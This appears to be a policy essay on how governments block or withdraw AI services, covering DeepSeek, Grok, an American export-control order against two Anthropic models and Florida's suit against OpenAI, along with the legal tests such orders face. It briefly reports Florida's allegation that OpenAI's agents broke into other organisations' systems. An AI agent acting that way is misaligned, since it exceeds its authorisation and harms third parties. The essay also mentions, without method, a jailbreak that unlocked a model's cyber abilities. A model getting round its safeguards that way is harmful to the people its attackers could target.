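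DeepSeek's chat still worked in Italy on 10 December 2025, when officials at the competition authority sent it a greeting and recorded its reply. The Cross-Border Data Forum describes DeepSeek as "effectively excluded from the Italian market", but that was true of new app users at most.

They were testing it for a separate case, which DeepSeek did settle. The competition authority had complained in April 2025 that DeepSeek did too little to warn users that its answers might be false. The only warning was a general notice in English that answers were "for reference only" (Cordone 2026, *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence*). DeepSeek asked to see the case file in August, attended a hearing in September and offered to show permanent warnings in Italian, translate its terms of use and work on reducing false answers. The authority accepted these commitments in December,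 gave DeepSeek 90 days to carry them out, and noted that the Italian terms would be the first national version of the site.

So one Italian authority had declared it unlawful for DeepSeek to process Italians' data, while another negotiated the wording of the warnings to its Italian users. DeepSeek's conduct makes sense if it was weighing how burdensome each demand was. A few banners and a translation cost almost nothing, but accepting that EU privacy law applied would have exposed it to regulators across the EU and raised questions about storing conversations in China.

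South Korea had a similar complaint and got further. Its privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service during an investigation, and DeepSeek stopped new downloads from 15 February 2025. In April the commission told DeepSeek to find a legal basis for sending data abroad, delete prompts it had transferred, and publish a privacy policy in Korean. It also recommended better protection of children's data and a local representative, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). By then, DeepSeek had added age checks and fixed several security flaws.

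Downloads resumed on 28 April. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that DeepSeek accepted only part of what the commission had asked and published a Korean privacy policy stating that it followed Korean law. DeepSeek had ten days to accept the main demands and 60 days to report on what it had done.

*DeepSeek resumes services in South Korea after privacy compliance* (Lee, 2025) calls the suspension self-imposed, and a commission official said that DeepSeek could decide when to resume. That may have made agreement easier. The Korean regulator listed what it wanted and left DeepSeek a way to return, as the Italian regulator had done for ChatGPT in 2023. Italy's order against DeepSeek listed violations but no conditions for lifting the ban, which it called "definitive". A provider that sees no way to end a block has no reason to comply, whatever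 it is losing. In Korea, DeepSeek also had only one privacy law and one regulator to satisfy, so it risked less by accepting the regulator's authority. The two cases are not enough to separate these explanations, but they show that the same company bargained with one democracy over privacy and rejected another's authority.

### What the Grok blocks achieved

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed the next day. DW reports that Malaysia's regulator had already asked X and xAI for effective safeguards and considered their replies inadequate. The companies were relying largely on users to report abusive images after the event, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. The Philippines announced a block on 15 January, and internet providers there cut access within 24 hours of the government's request.

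The blocks removed only part of the service, because X's own version of Grok did not depend on the blocked website. People who made some effort could still reach the blocked part.

All the same, the three governments received promises quickly:

- In the Philippines, xAI contacted the cybercrime agency. It pledged to disable features that could produce deepfakes and to exclude all pornographic material, according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026). Access returned on 21 January, after a technical assessment by several agencies that Darang (2026) describes in *Philippines lifts ban on xAI's Grok after corrective actions*.
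- In Malaysia, X's representatives met the communications ministry and the regulator on 21 January. The regulator lifted the block two days later, after X confirmed that it had put the required measures in place (Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) has the statement). It had also hired lawyers to begin legal proceedings.
- In Indonesia, X sent the ministry a letter promising stronger technical safeguards, limits on certain features, tighter internal rules and a procedure for handling incidents, according to MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026). The ministry announced a conditional return on 1 February, which The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) also reports. ContentAsia had earlier counted Indonesia among the countries that had restored access by 26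 January, so that report was early.

Business Today's *Indonesia restores access to Elon Musk's Grok under conditional approval* (2026) credits the blocks with forcing xAI to obey local law. The order of events makes that doubtful. X had limited Grok's image tool to paying subscribers by 11 January. On 14 January it stopped the Grok account on X from editing images of real people into revealing clothing, for free and paying users everywhere, and said it would block some images in countries where they were illegal. The promises listed above all came after 14 January.

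By 14 January larger markets were also applying pressure. The European Commission had told X to preserve its documents about Grok. Ofcom, the British regulator, had opened an investigation on 12 January under a law that allows fines of up to a tenth of a company's worldwide revenue, and British ministers had raised the possibility of blocking X altogether. Ars Technica's *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* links the change to investigations in several countries, notably Britain, and in California. (The Commission opened its formal investigation only on 26 January, so that step cannot explain the change.)

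The part of the service that changed also suggests that pressure from Britain and the others mattered more than the blocks. The restrictions of 14 January covered Grok inside X, which none of the three Southeast Asian governments had blocked. Grok's own app and website, which they had blocked, could reportedly still produce such images. If the blocks had been the main cause, xAI would probably have fixed the blocked website first.

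The blocks may have contributed in other ways. Indonesia and Malaysia acted before Ofcom opened its investigation, and may have made a British block look more likely. They also got the company to negotiate, after Malaysia's regulator had found its replies to earlier requests inadequate. The promise in the Philippines went further than anything X had announced, since the agency said the platform would no longer use "any content manipulation", as Reuters' *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026) reports. But when regulators there explained why they had restored access, they cited measures that included X's worldwide restrictions, according to *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content* in FEU Advocate, a student newspaper. If xAI was mostly offering the three governments what it had already built, complying took almost no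 extra effort, and even a weak block of a small market would have been enough to persuade it.

The promises are hard to check from outside. Indonesia's ministry said it would test X's claims and suspend Grok again if it found violations, and the Philippine agency said it would keep monitoring the app. A government that can restore a block within a day keeps some leverage over the company after access returns. The Italian regulator kept similar leverage over OpenAI in 2023 by suspending its order instead of cancelling it and reserving the right to take urgent action again if OpenAI fell short.

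### Whether a leaky block gives leverage

Even if a block fails to protect people who are determined to reach a service, it can cost the provider enough to make it comply. If complying costs $10 million and the block lasts 12 months, the formula gives the highest leakage at which the provider would still comply.

| Value of the market per month | Highest leakage at which the provider gives way |
| --- | --- |
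| $0.5 million | None: the provider holds out even against a perfect block |
| $1 million | 17% |
| $2 million | 58% |
| $5 million | 83% |

A leaky block can therefore be enough in a large market, while a tighter block adds little in a small one. In the $2 million market, the provider loses $14.4 million if 40% leaks past a DNS block, and $21.6 million if better equipment cuts leakage to 10%. Both losses exceed $10 million, so the traffic inspection described earlier adds nothing to the government's leverage. A democracy that wants a bargaining tool may not need the more intrusive methods.

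The share of users who get around a block probably overstates the share of revenue the provider keeps. Someone using a VPN may appear to be in another country, where local advertisers have no reason to reach them, and new customers may find it harder to pay. These losses matter less to a provider that relies on worldwide subscriptions. A provider can also help users get around a block, as Telegram did in Russia, and X's brief return in Brazil shows that a large company can evade a block, intentionally or not.

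### Undressing sites have nothing to concede

Some services cannot comply without closing. ClothOff, for example, uses AI to turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. Its customers come for that, so a regulator who tells it to stop is in effect telling it to close.

Suppose such a site makes $500,000 a month worldwide, a tenth of it from one country. A 12-month block there with 25% leakage would cost the site $450,000, while closing for the same period would cost it $6 million. Geoblocking only that country would lose the site the same customers as the block, so it has no financial reason to do that either. The threat of a national block therefore cannot make the site comply, and a block is worth imposing only if it reduces the number of people who use the site.

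On 1 October 2025, Italy's privacy regulator ordered ClothOff to stop processing Italians' data. The operator is a company registered in the British Virgin Islands (Liguori and Ciapparelli, 2025, *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff*). The order relied on the same kind of power that had failed to close DeepSeek's website. In the United States, a Yale Law School clinic sued ClothOff but had trouble finding the defendants, according to TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake*. Apple and Google had removed the app from their stores and most social networks had banned it, but it was still available on the web and through a Telegram bot.

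San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued ClothOff and other operators in August 2024. A former employee told the German magazine Der Spiegel that ClothOff's operators seemed unimpressed and had bought a network of at least ten competing services, according to *Nudify apps plan to dominate deepfake* (2025). The lawsuit had more effect on other operators, with two settlements and 11 websites shut down in California, according to Indicator's *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*. Lawsuits can evidently frighten some of these businesses, but an operator like ClothOff can buy the ones whose owners want to leave.

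The companies that undressing sites depend on have much more to lose than the sites. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by a British research organisation that studies online harms, finds that a small number of connected operators run many of the sites on shared hosting. It also finds that customers can avoid card companies' checks by paying with Telegram Stars, a currency they buy through Apple's or Google's app store. Between April and July 2025, Facebook and Instagram carried more than 600 identical advertisements for such tools aimed at British users, despite a promise by their owner, Meta, to stop this. ISD still found undressing apps through the app stores in March 2026. Apple, Google, Meta and Telegram would lose very little by dropping these services, and a government can make keeping them expensive.

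Prosecutors can also seize a site's domain name. In September 2026 the Manhattan district attorney seized 12 domains under a court order, after finding that the sites had made fake pornography of 1,200 people (Manhattan District Attorney's Office, *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). A seized name stops working everywhere, including for people with a VPN. The operators can register new names, but they lose their links and search rankings and have to find their customers again.

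Italy has also warned the people who make the images. Garante Privacy (2026) describes a formal warning to users of tools such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff that creating and sharing such images without consent may be a crime and a breach of data protection law. Teenagers who could damage their reputation or lose their place at school have far more reason to heed a warning than an anonymous company in the Caribbean.

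### Open-weight models outlast a block

The bargaining model assumes that a provider controls its service and can change it, but that assumption fails for open-weight models. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone copy, alter and sell it. Microsoft was offering R1 on its own cloud service the day before the Italian order. If DeepSeek had shut down the following week, R1 would have remained available from Microsoft and many others. DeepSeek could not have recalled the copies even if the Italian regulator had persuaded it to try.

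DeepSeek's full R1 model is difficult to run at home. Its 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, while an ordinary laptop has 16 or 32. Even at half a byte each, they need about 336 gigabytes, which requires specialised equipment. But DeepSeek also published much smaller models trained on R1's answers, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters, and these run on a laptop. They are less capable, but good enough for many purposes. Image models are smaller still, so a person with a good gaming computer can make fake nudes without any website that a regulator could block.

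Whether downloadable copies of a model undermine a block depends on the government's reason for it. Italy objected to how DeepSeek handled personal data. An Italian who uses R1 on a European company's servers, or on a private computer, sends nothing to DeepSeek. Open weights make a block like Italy's less disruptive, because people can keep using the model while avoiding the company. But the same copies defeat a block meant to keep people from using the model's capabilities.

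A government could try to block the sites that distribute the weights. The largest, Hugging Face, hosts more than a million models, most of them harmless, so this would cause a lot of overblocking. It would also work less well than blocking a chatbot. Users have to get around a chatbot block every time, but they need to download weights only once and can then share them by file-sharing or on a disk. Blocking or fining companies that host a harmful model as an easy-to-use app is more practical. This doesn't affect skilled users, but it makes access harder for casual users, who are much more numerous.

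### Dangerous capabilities

Most of the cases so far concern harm to people in the country that ordered the cut, such as Italians whose data a company collects or Malaysians whose photographs someone alters. But someone who uses a model to build weapons or break into computer systems can be anywhere, so a Philippine block does not protect a hospital in Manila from an attacker in another country.

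Suppose 100 people in the world would use a certain model for a serious attack, and three of them live in the country that blocks it. If 80% of such people get round the block, as the heavy abusers did in the earlier example, the block stops an average of 0.6 of the 100 attackers. Meanwhile, most ordinary users in that country lose access to the model, including security staff who could have used it to find weaknesses before the attackers did.

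A withdrawal order works better if the provider obeys it. When the United States restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, Anthropic turned them off for customers worldwide, so a VPN could not restore access. The United States could do this because Anthropic is an American company whose staff, money and computers are largely within reach of American law. Britain or Indonesia could not have forced Anthropic to do the same, nor could the United States force DeepSeek to. No government can withdraw a model worldwide once its weights are public.

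A country without that reach could still threaten to block the service unless the provider adds safeguards against dangerous uses. The EU might succeed because its market is large, but a small country acting alone probably would not. A provider can also limit its concessions to the place that demands them, as X did when it offered to block certain images only where they were illegal. That may be enough for a deepfake law, but for a dangerous capability the regulator would have to insist on a change for every user worldwide. Such a change would cost the provider more and give other governments reason to object that one country is setting their rules.

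## Legal powers to block and the limits on them

Italy's privacy regulator could declare DeepSeek's data processing unlawful, but no law let it order internet providers to block the site. Other authorities have such powers, but lawmakers mostly wrote them for unsafe products, social networks or pirated films, so applying them to a chatbot often requires some interpretation.

### Three routes in the European Union

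The EU's AI Act treats the models behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude as "general-purpose" models. Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise their providers, so a single member state cannot act alone. *Article 93*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets the Commission request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make any resulting promises binding.

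This is a withdrawal order. It should work on a company with European customers and revenue, but it would probably work no better on DeepSeek than the Italian order did.

A model provider facing such a request has the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), according to a recital that appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. The authority must state its exact grounds, tell the provider how to challenge the decision, and allow it at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case the authority may act first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and review the measure promptly.

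That regulation also contains the EU power closest to the one the Italian regulator lacked. National authorities use it against unsafe goods such as toys and chargers, and myctrl.tools' *Article 74.5* shows that the AI Act leaves the same powers in place for AI systems. If nothing else can remove a serious risk, an authority may order the removal of online content about the product or the display of a warning to visitors. If the recipient disobeys, the authority may require online intermediaries to restrict access to the website or app. Each member state chooses whether its authority can do this alone or must apply to a court, and the article sets no time limit. Under the same article, one country could therefore need a judge's approval to block an AI service that another could block without it.

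The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms and other intermediaries, sets much stricter conditions for blocking. Prighter's *Powers of Digital Services Coordinators* (2025) reproduces Article 51, under which a national regulator can ask a court for a block only after exhausting its other powers. The breach must still be causing serious harm and must involve a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. The regulator must first have the company's management produce a plan for ending the breach, and then give interested parties at least two weeks to comment. The court's order lasts four weeks, and the regulator can extend it by four weeks at a time, up to a maximum number of extensions set by the court.

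Ireland's version matters most for Grok because X has its European headquarters in Dublin. Under the text in the Law Reform Commission's *Digital Services Act 2024* (2024), the regulator must apply to the High Court for a blocking order, and both the internet provider and the targeted service must receive notice. Either can ask the court to change or end the order if circumstances change. The court can bind app stores as well as internet providers. The European Commission can also start the process against the largest platforms, so an EU attempt to block X over Grok would go through the Irish High Court, but the order would cut access only in Ireland.

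These conditions would have ruled out a block of DeepSeek over privacy, because unlawfully sending personal data to China does not threaten anyone's life or safety. A regulator would have a better case against a service that makes sexual images of children. It is less clear whether the Digital Services Act covers a standalone chatbot, because the law concerns services that carry other people's content.

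### Britain's court orders

Ofcom cannot block a website without a court order. Section 144 of Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* lets it seek a service restriction order against companies the website depends on, such as payment firms, search engines and advertising networks. If such an order has failed to prevent significant harm, or probably would fail, Ofcom can seek an access restriction order under section 146, which binds internet providers and app stores. Both orders also have interim versions. The court has to find an order proportionate, and the order has to state when it expires.

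When Parliament passed the Act in 2023, it covered search services, pornography sites and services where users see each other's content. A chatbot that only answers one person at a time could fall outside it. Grok fell within its scope because it operates inside X, which is one reason ministers talked about blocking X.

*Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of 'high bar'* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Ofcom told an audience in Edinburgh in January 2026 that it could still seek to block X but would first have to clear a high bar. Ofcom has come closer to using the power against a suicide forum. MLex's *UK regulator might seek court order for business-disruption measures against suicide forum* (2026) reports that Ofcom was "prepared to seek a court order" in early January. On 13 May, having fined the forum £950,000, Ofcom announced that it was preparing an application in case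 the breach continued. The deadline then passed without a public update, according to Linklaters' *The UK's Online Safety Act heats up* (2026). A site that discusses methods of suicide is about as strong a case as Ofcom will find, yet it had not applied for a court order after four months of public warnings. This delay protects lawful services from hasty blocks, but it also leaves people exposed to a dangerous site.

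### The American TikTok law

In April 2024, Congress passed a law that relied on app stores and hosting companies to cut off TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act gave TikTok's owner, ByteDance, 270 days to sell the American business. If ByteDance missed the deadline, app stores could not distribute or update the app, and hosting companies could not provide it with servers or storage. A company that disobeyed faced a penalty of up to $5,000 per American user, or a theoretical $850 billion for 170 million users.

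The law placed no duty on internet providers or users. Someone who already had the app could lawfully keep using it, with or without a VPN, although it would gradually stop working as it lost updates and American servers. Congress was able to avoid building a filter into the country's networks because Apple, Google and Oracle, the cloud company that hosted TikTok's American data, were all within reach of American courts.

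The president can extend the law to other apps that companies in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea control, but only if users can view content that other users create. DeepSeek's chatbot shows people only their own conversations, so it probably falls outside the law.

| Power | Who carries out the cut | Who decides | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The model's provider | The European Commission | None |
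| EU market surveillance, Article 14 | Online intermediaries | A national authority, in some countries with a court | None |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 51 | Internet providers, and app stores in Ireland | A national court | Four weeks, renewable |
| British Online Safety Act, section 146 | Internet providers and app stores | A court | The order states its own |
| American TikTok law | App stores and hosting companies | Congress | Until a qualifying sale |

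### What judges have required

Human rights treaties protect the freedom to receive information as well as to publish it, so a block affects a service's users as well as its owner. Governments may restrict that freedom if the restriction passes a four-part test. For example, a ministry might block a chatbot because teenagers use it to make sexual images of classmates.

1. Legality: a law must already exist that is public and precise enough for the company to foresee the consequences of its conduct.
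2. Legitimate aim: the purpose must be one that the treaty recognises. Protecting the classmates' rights qualifies, and sparing the government embarrassment does not.
3. Necessity: no milder measure would do. If the provider could switch off image editing within a day, blocking the whole chatbot is hard to justify.
4. Proportionality: the benefit must outweigh the loss to everyone who used the chatbot for something else.

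The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey in *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* in 2012. A Turkish court had wanted to block one website that it considered insulting to the memory of Atatürk, the founder of the republic. The telecoms authority said it could do this only by blocking all of Google Sites, which hosted the page, and the court agreed. Yıldırım, a doctoral student, lost access to his own academic website. The European judges found that Turkish law did not authorise blocking an entire hosting service, that nobody had told Google it was hosting illegal content, and that the Turkish court had ignored the effect on other people. They accepted that blocking can be lawful, provided that the law tightly controls its scope and courts can review it effectively.

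*Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020) concerned the same problem at the level of IP addresses. Kharitonov ran a news website about electronic publishing. Russian authorities blocked its IP address because another site sharing it carried folk tales about cannabis. The court found that Russian law had no safeguard against such collateral blocking. The authorities did not have to weigh the effect on other sites at the same address or notify their owners, and Russian courts checked only whether the agency had the power to act. On the same day, in *Engels v. Russia*, the court ruled against an order to remove a web page about circumvention tools, because such tools have many lawful uses.

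The EU's Court of Justice has been more willing to let internet providers choose how to block. In *UPC Telekabel Wien* (2014), film companies wanted an Austrian internet provider to stop its customers from reaching a pirate site. The court allowed an order that specified only the result, provided that the provider's method did not needlessly cut users off from lawful material, and that it at least made the illegal material difficult to reach and seriously discouraged people from trying. Users must also be able to challenge the provider's measures in court once they know about them. A block that some people get around can therefore be lawful in the EU, but one that deters hardly anyone cannot, so the evidence on circumvention is legally relevant.

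The US Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). The court assumed, without deciding, that the law affected speech protected by the First Amendment. It found that the law served an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech by preventing China from collecting data on 170 million Americans. It also found that the law did not burden substantially more speech than necessary, since a sale would have let the app continue. The justices stressed that their ruling was narrow. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but doubted that the law would work, since a determined adversary might switch to another app. He also welcomed the court's decision to disregard classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers had not seen.

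The American standard is easier for a government to meet than the human rights test because it does not require the government to choose the least restrictive measure that would work. Neither standard settles how much protection a chatbot's answers deserve. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, to treat its chatbots' output as speech. Even if other judges agreed, blocking a chatbot would still affect users' freedom to seek information.

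### Seven things to check in a blocking order

These laws and judgments suggest seven questions about any order.

- Published law: did a public law authorise this kind of cut beforehand? Turkey's did not in Yıldırım's case.
- Stated reasons: did the authority explain its grounds in enough detail for the company to answer them? The EU's market surveillance law requires this.
- Independent court: did a judge who is free to refuse approve the order? The Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act both require a court.
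- Narrow target: did the order spare lawful services and features as far as possible? Kharitonov's website did not survive this question.
- Notice: did the provider get a chance to respond or fix the problem first?
- Appeal: can the provider, and users who lose access, challenge the order quickly enough for a victory to matter?
- End date: does the order expire unless somebody renews it? The four-week limit in the Digital Services Act puts the burden on the regulator.

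An order can do well on all seven and still have a bad purpose, which the second part of the human rights test covers.

### Turkey and Indonesia against Grok

A criminal judge of peace in Ankara issued Turkey's July 2025 order, which left Grok itself available. According to Global Voices, the posts insulted President Erdoğan, Atatürk and religious values, and Yaman Akdeniz, a law professor in Istanbul, put their number at about 50. xAI said it had been removing inappropriate posts and had acted against hate speech since learning of the content.

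This was not the first Turkish order against Grok's posts. *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds*, from the Stockholm Center for Freedom, which Turkish exiles founded, reports on four other cases analysed by the monitoring platform Expression Interrupted. The cases date from February 2025 to August 2026. The 12 posts concerned allegations that a deputy minister's relative got a civil service job without the required exam, that another deputy minister had manipulated the stock market, that one university had made an irregular appointment, and that another had issued fake diplomas. In September 2025 a court also ordered a block on Grok's whole X account, but nobody has enforced it.

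The courts in those cases relied on national security and public order. Article 8/A of Turkey's internet law lets the authorities block content on those grounds before a judge has reviewed the decision, which they must submit to a judge of peace within 24 hours. The judge then has 48 hours to rule. In 2017 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, criticised the fact that appeals against these judges' decisions went to another judge of peace rather than to a higher court.

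Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok's own service in January 2026 without needing a judge's approval. It used a 2020 ministerial regulation that forbids platforms to carry prohibited content and lets the ministry order internet providers to cut access. The regulation defines prohibited content to include material that disturbs public order, which could cover a great deal. The ministry publicly gave a clear reason, non-consensual sexual deepfakes, and summoned X's representatives when it imposed the block. It called the measure temporary but set no end date, and restored access conditionally about three weeks later. An appeal was possible, since an administrative court in Jakarta had ruled in 2020 that the government's 2019 internet shutdown in Papua was unlawful, though that judgment came about nine months after the shutdown ended.

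Turkey therefore does better than Indonesia on two of the most important questions, because it involved a judge and had a far narrower target. Its target could be narrower partly because X can hide a single post from users in one country, which an internet provider cannot do with encrypted traffic. Indonesia also faced a tool that would make a new image for each request, so it had no fixed list of items to remove.

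The ranking reverses when the orders are judged by their purpose. Sexual deepfakes injure identifiable people, and governments have a duty to protect them. In *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021), by contrast, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey's conviction of a man for insulting Erdoğan in Facebook posts. It found that a head of state should not have special protection from insult and told the country to change the law. Some of Grok's July posts were vulgar abuse that many democracies would let a platform remove. But the 12 posts in the other cases were about the conduct of officials and institutions, and the courts had no evident security reason to hide them.

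### The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the United States restricted access to an American company's models with fewer legal checks than Indonesia or Turkey used against Grok. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June it received the government's letter barring foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using the models. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

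Export law can reach people inside the country because showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The rule is much harder to apply to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users than to a factory that knows its engineers. The government presumably knew this, although CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not demand a general shutdown.

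#### The government's reasons

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials feared that hostile states or criminals could use it to access the model's full ability to find and exploit software flaws. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed Anthropic's response. By this account, Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities, and Anthropic brushed off the government's first calls.

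A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Officials said they had told Anthropic that the model's release would be the first test of an executive order on AI that President Trump signed on 2 June. DW's two reports differ on whether the order made vetting compulsory. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, describes federal vetting before release as a requirement, while Sobhan describes a voluntary framework under which companies offer models to the government for up to 30 days. If the framework was voluntary, the government used a compulsory power to punish what it saw as poor cooperation with it.

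#### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic complied but argued that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix the flaws. It also warned that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all releases of new frontier models, since no provider can make a model immune to jailbreaks. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases, but it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

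Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that, in further testing, weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. If this is right, it is a strong argument against withdrawing the model, which achieves little when others offer the same help. But Anthropic is defending its own product, and the government's side comes largely from unnamed officials.

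#### The terms of release

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, a group of more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed the terms in a letter that Reuters saw. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company fell short.

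Anthropic also trained a new safety filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but wrongly stops more ordinary programming requests. The company promised designated officials early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing.

The order ended after 18 days with a concrete change to the product, as the Italian order against ChatGPT had. But Italy's regulator had published its conditions, while Anthropic had to learn the government's concerns in private talks. Promises about future models also go well beyond fixing one jailbreak.

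A court would have had difficulty reviewing the order. Export controls of this kind normally rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies. A company can still argue that the government violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but it cannot challenge a decision solely because the evidence was poor.

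Under the EU's AI Act, the minimum of ten working days for a hearing would have taken at least 14 of those 18 days. If Fable 5 had been as dangerous as officials feared, that delay might have been harmful, and the Commission could have used the exception for urgent cases to act at once. It would still have had to give its exact grounds and then hear Anthropic's objections promptly. Those duties would have met Anthropic's main complaints without slowing down an emergency order.

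### Florida's request against OpenAI

Florida is asking a court for permission first. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 under the state's consumer protection law and common law. The state accuses them of hiding ChatGPT's risks and marketing it to children. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved the case to federal court because the complaint also cites a federal law on children's privacy. Mealey's' *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported on 10 September, more than three months after Florida sued, that the federal judge had decided she had no jurisdiction and sent the case back.

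On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, which would apply until the case ends. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the order would require OpenAI to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent, and stop misrepresenting the product's safety. ChatGPT would have to stop using first-person language and prolonging conversations to keep people engaged. The broadest request would forbid OpenAI to develop new models without independent safety guardrails. As evidence, the state cites incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face and a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare.

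The motion argues that OpenAI has already endorsed such limits and has in effect asked the government to "tie them to the mast". But a company's support for regulation in general does not show that it would accept these terms, or that a state judge has the power to impose them. A ban on minors is close to a withdrawal order for one group, and OpenAI could enforce it only by checking adults' ages too. Granting the request about new models would have effects far outside Florida, because OpenAI does not train a separate model for each state. Pennsylvania's blocking law failed in 2004 partly because of its effects outside the state. A ban on first-person language would also raise the unsettled question of whether a chatbot's output is speech.

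Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* lists the case as under deliberation. OpenAI knows the state's reasons and can answer them in court before anyone loses access.

### Does procedure separate democratic blocking from authoritarian blocking?

The table applies the seven questions to all four cases. Florida's column describes what the state has requested and how the court would handle the request.

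| Question | Turkey, July 2025 | Indonesia, January 2026 | United States, June 2026 | Florida, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published law | Yes | Yes, with a broad definition | Law public, letter unpublished | Yes, a general consumer law |
| Stated reasons | Insults | Sexual deepfakes | No specifics in the letter | Detailed, in a public motion |
| Independent court | A judge, with doubtful independence | None beforehand | None | Yes, before any order |
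| Narrow target | About 50 posts | All of Grok's own service | Two models, for everyone in practice | Minors, but also all new models |
| Notice | xAI learned of the posts, timing unclear | Little | 90 minutes, by one account | Yes |
| Appeal | To a similar judge, then higher courts | Administrative court | Very limited | Yes |
| End date | None known | "Temporary", no date | None, lifted after 18 days | End of the case |

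Procedure alone probably does not make blocking democratic, since by that standard Turkey would rank above the United States. Authoritarian governments often have published laws, written orders and judges, and these procedures are easy to adopt when the judges rarely refuse.

A useful test of the limits on blocking powers is whether the government ever loses in court and how soon it obeys. American judges struck down Pennsylvania's blocking law. Turkey's Constitutional Court also ruled against a ban on Twitter in 2014, and access returned the next day. It ruled against the block on Wikipedia too, but only in December 2019, after the site had been blocked for more than two and a half years. By the time of a ruling that late, the government has had most of what it wanted. By this test, states differ in degree, and a democracy can slip when it acts without a judge, as the United States did in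 June.

Courts also cannot seriously examine each block when there are too many. Turkish authorities blocked more than 232,000 websites and domain names in 2025, or about 636 a day, according to a count cited by the Stockholm Center for Freedom. Spain's football blocks have a similar weakness, because a judge approved the system in advance and does not check each address before a match. Spain's blocks target pirated football rather than news, but the owner of an innocent website has the same trouble finding anyone to hear a complaint.

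The clearest difference in kind between blocking orders is what they forbid. An order that hides allegations of corruption from voters protects officials from the people who are supposed to judge them, and no procedure can make that legitimate. Orders against sexual deepfakes or unlawful data collection don't have that purpose, even when a ministry issues them hastily and without a court. But governments seldom announce a bad purpose. The Turkish courts cited national security when they ordered posts about exams and diplomas hidden.

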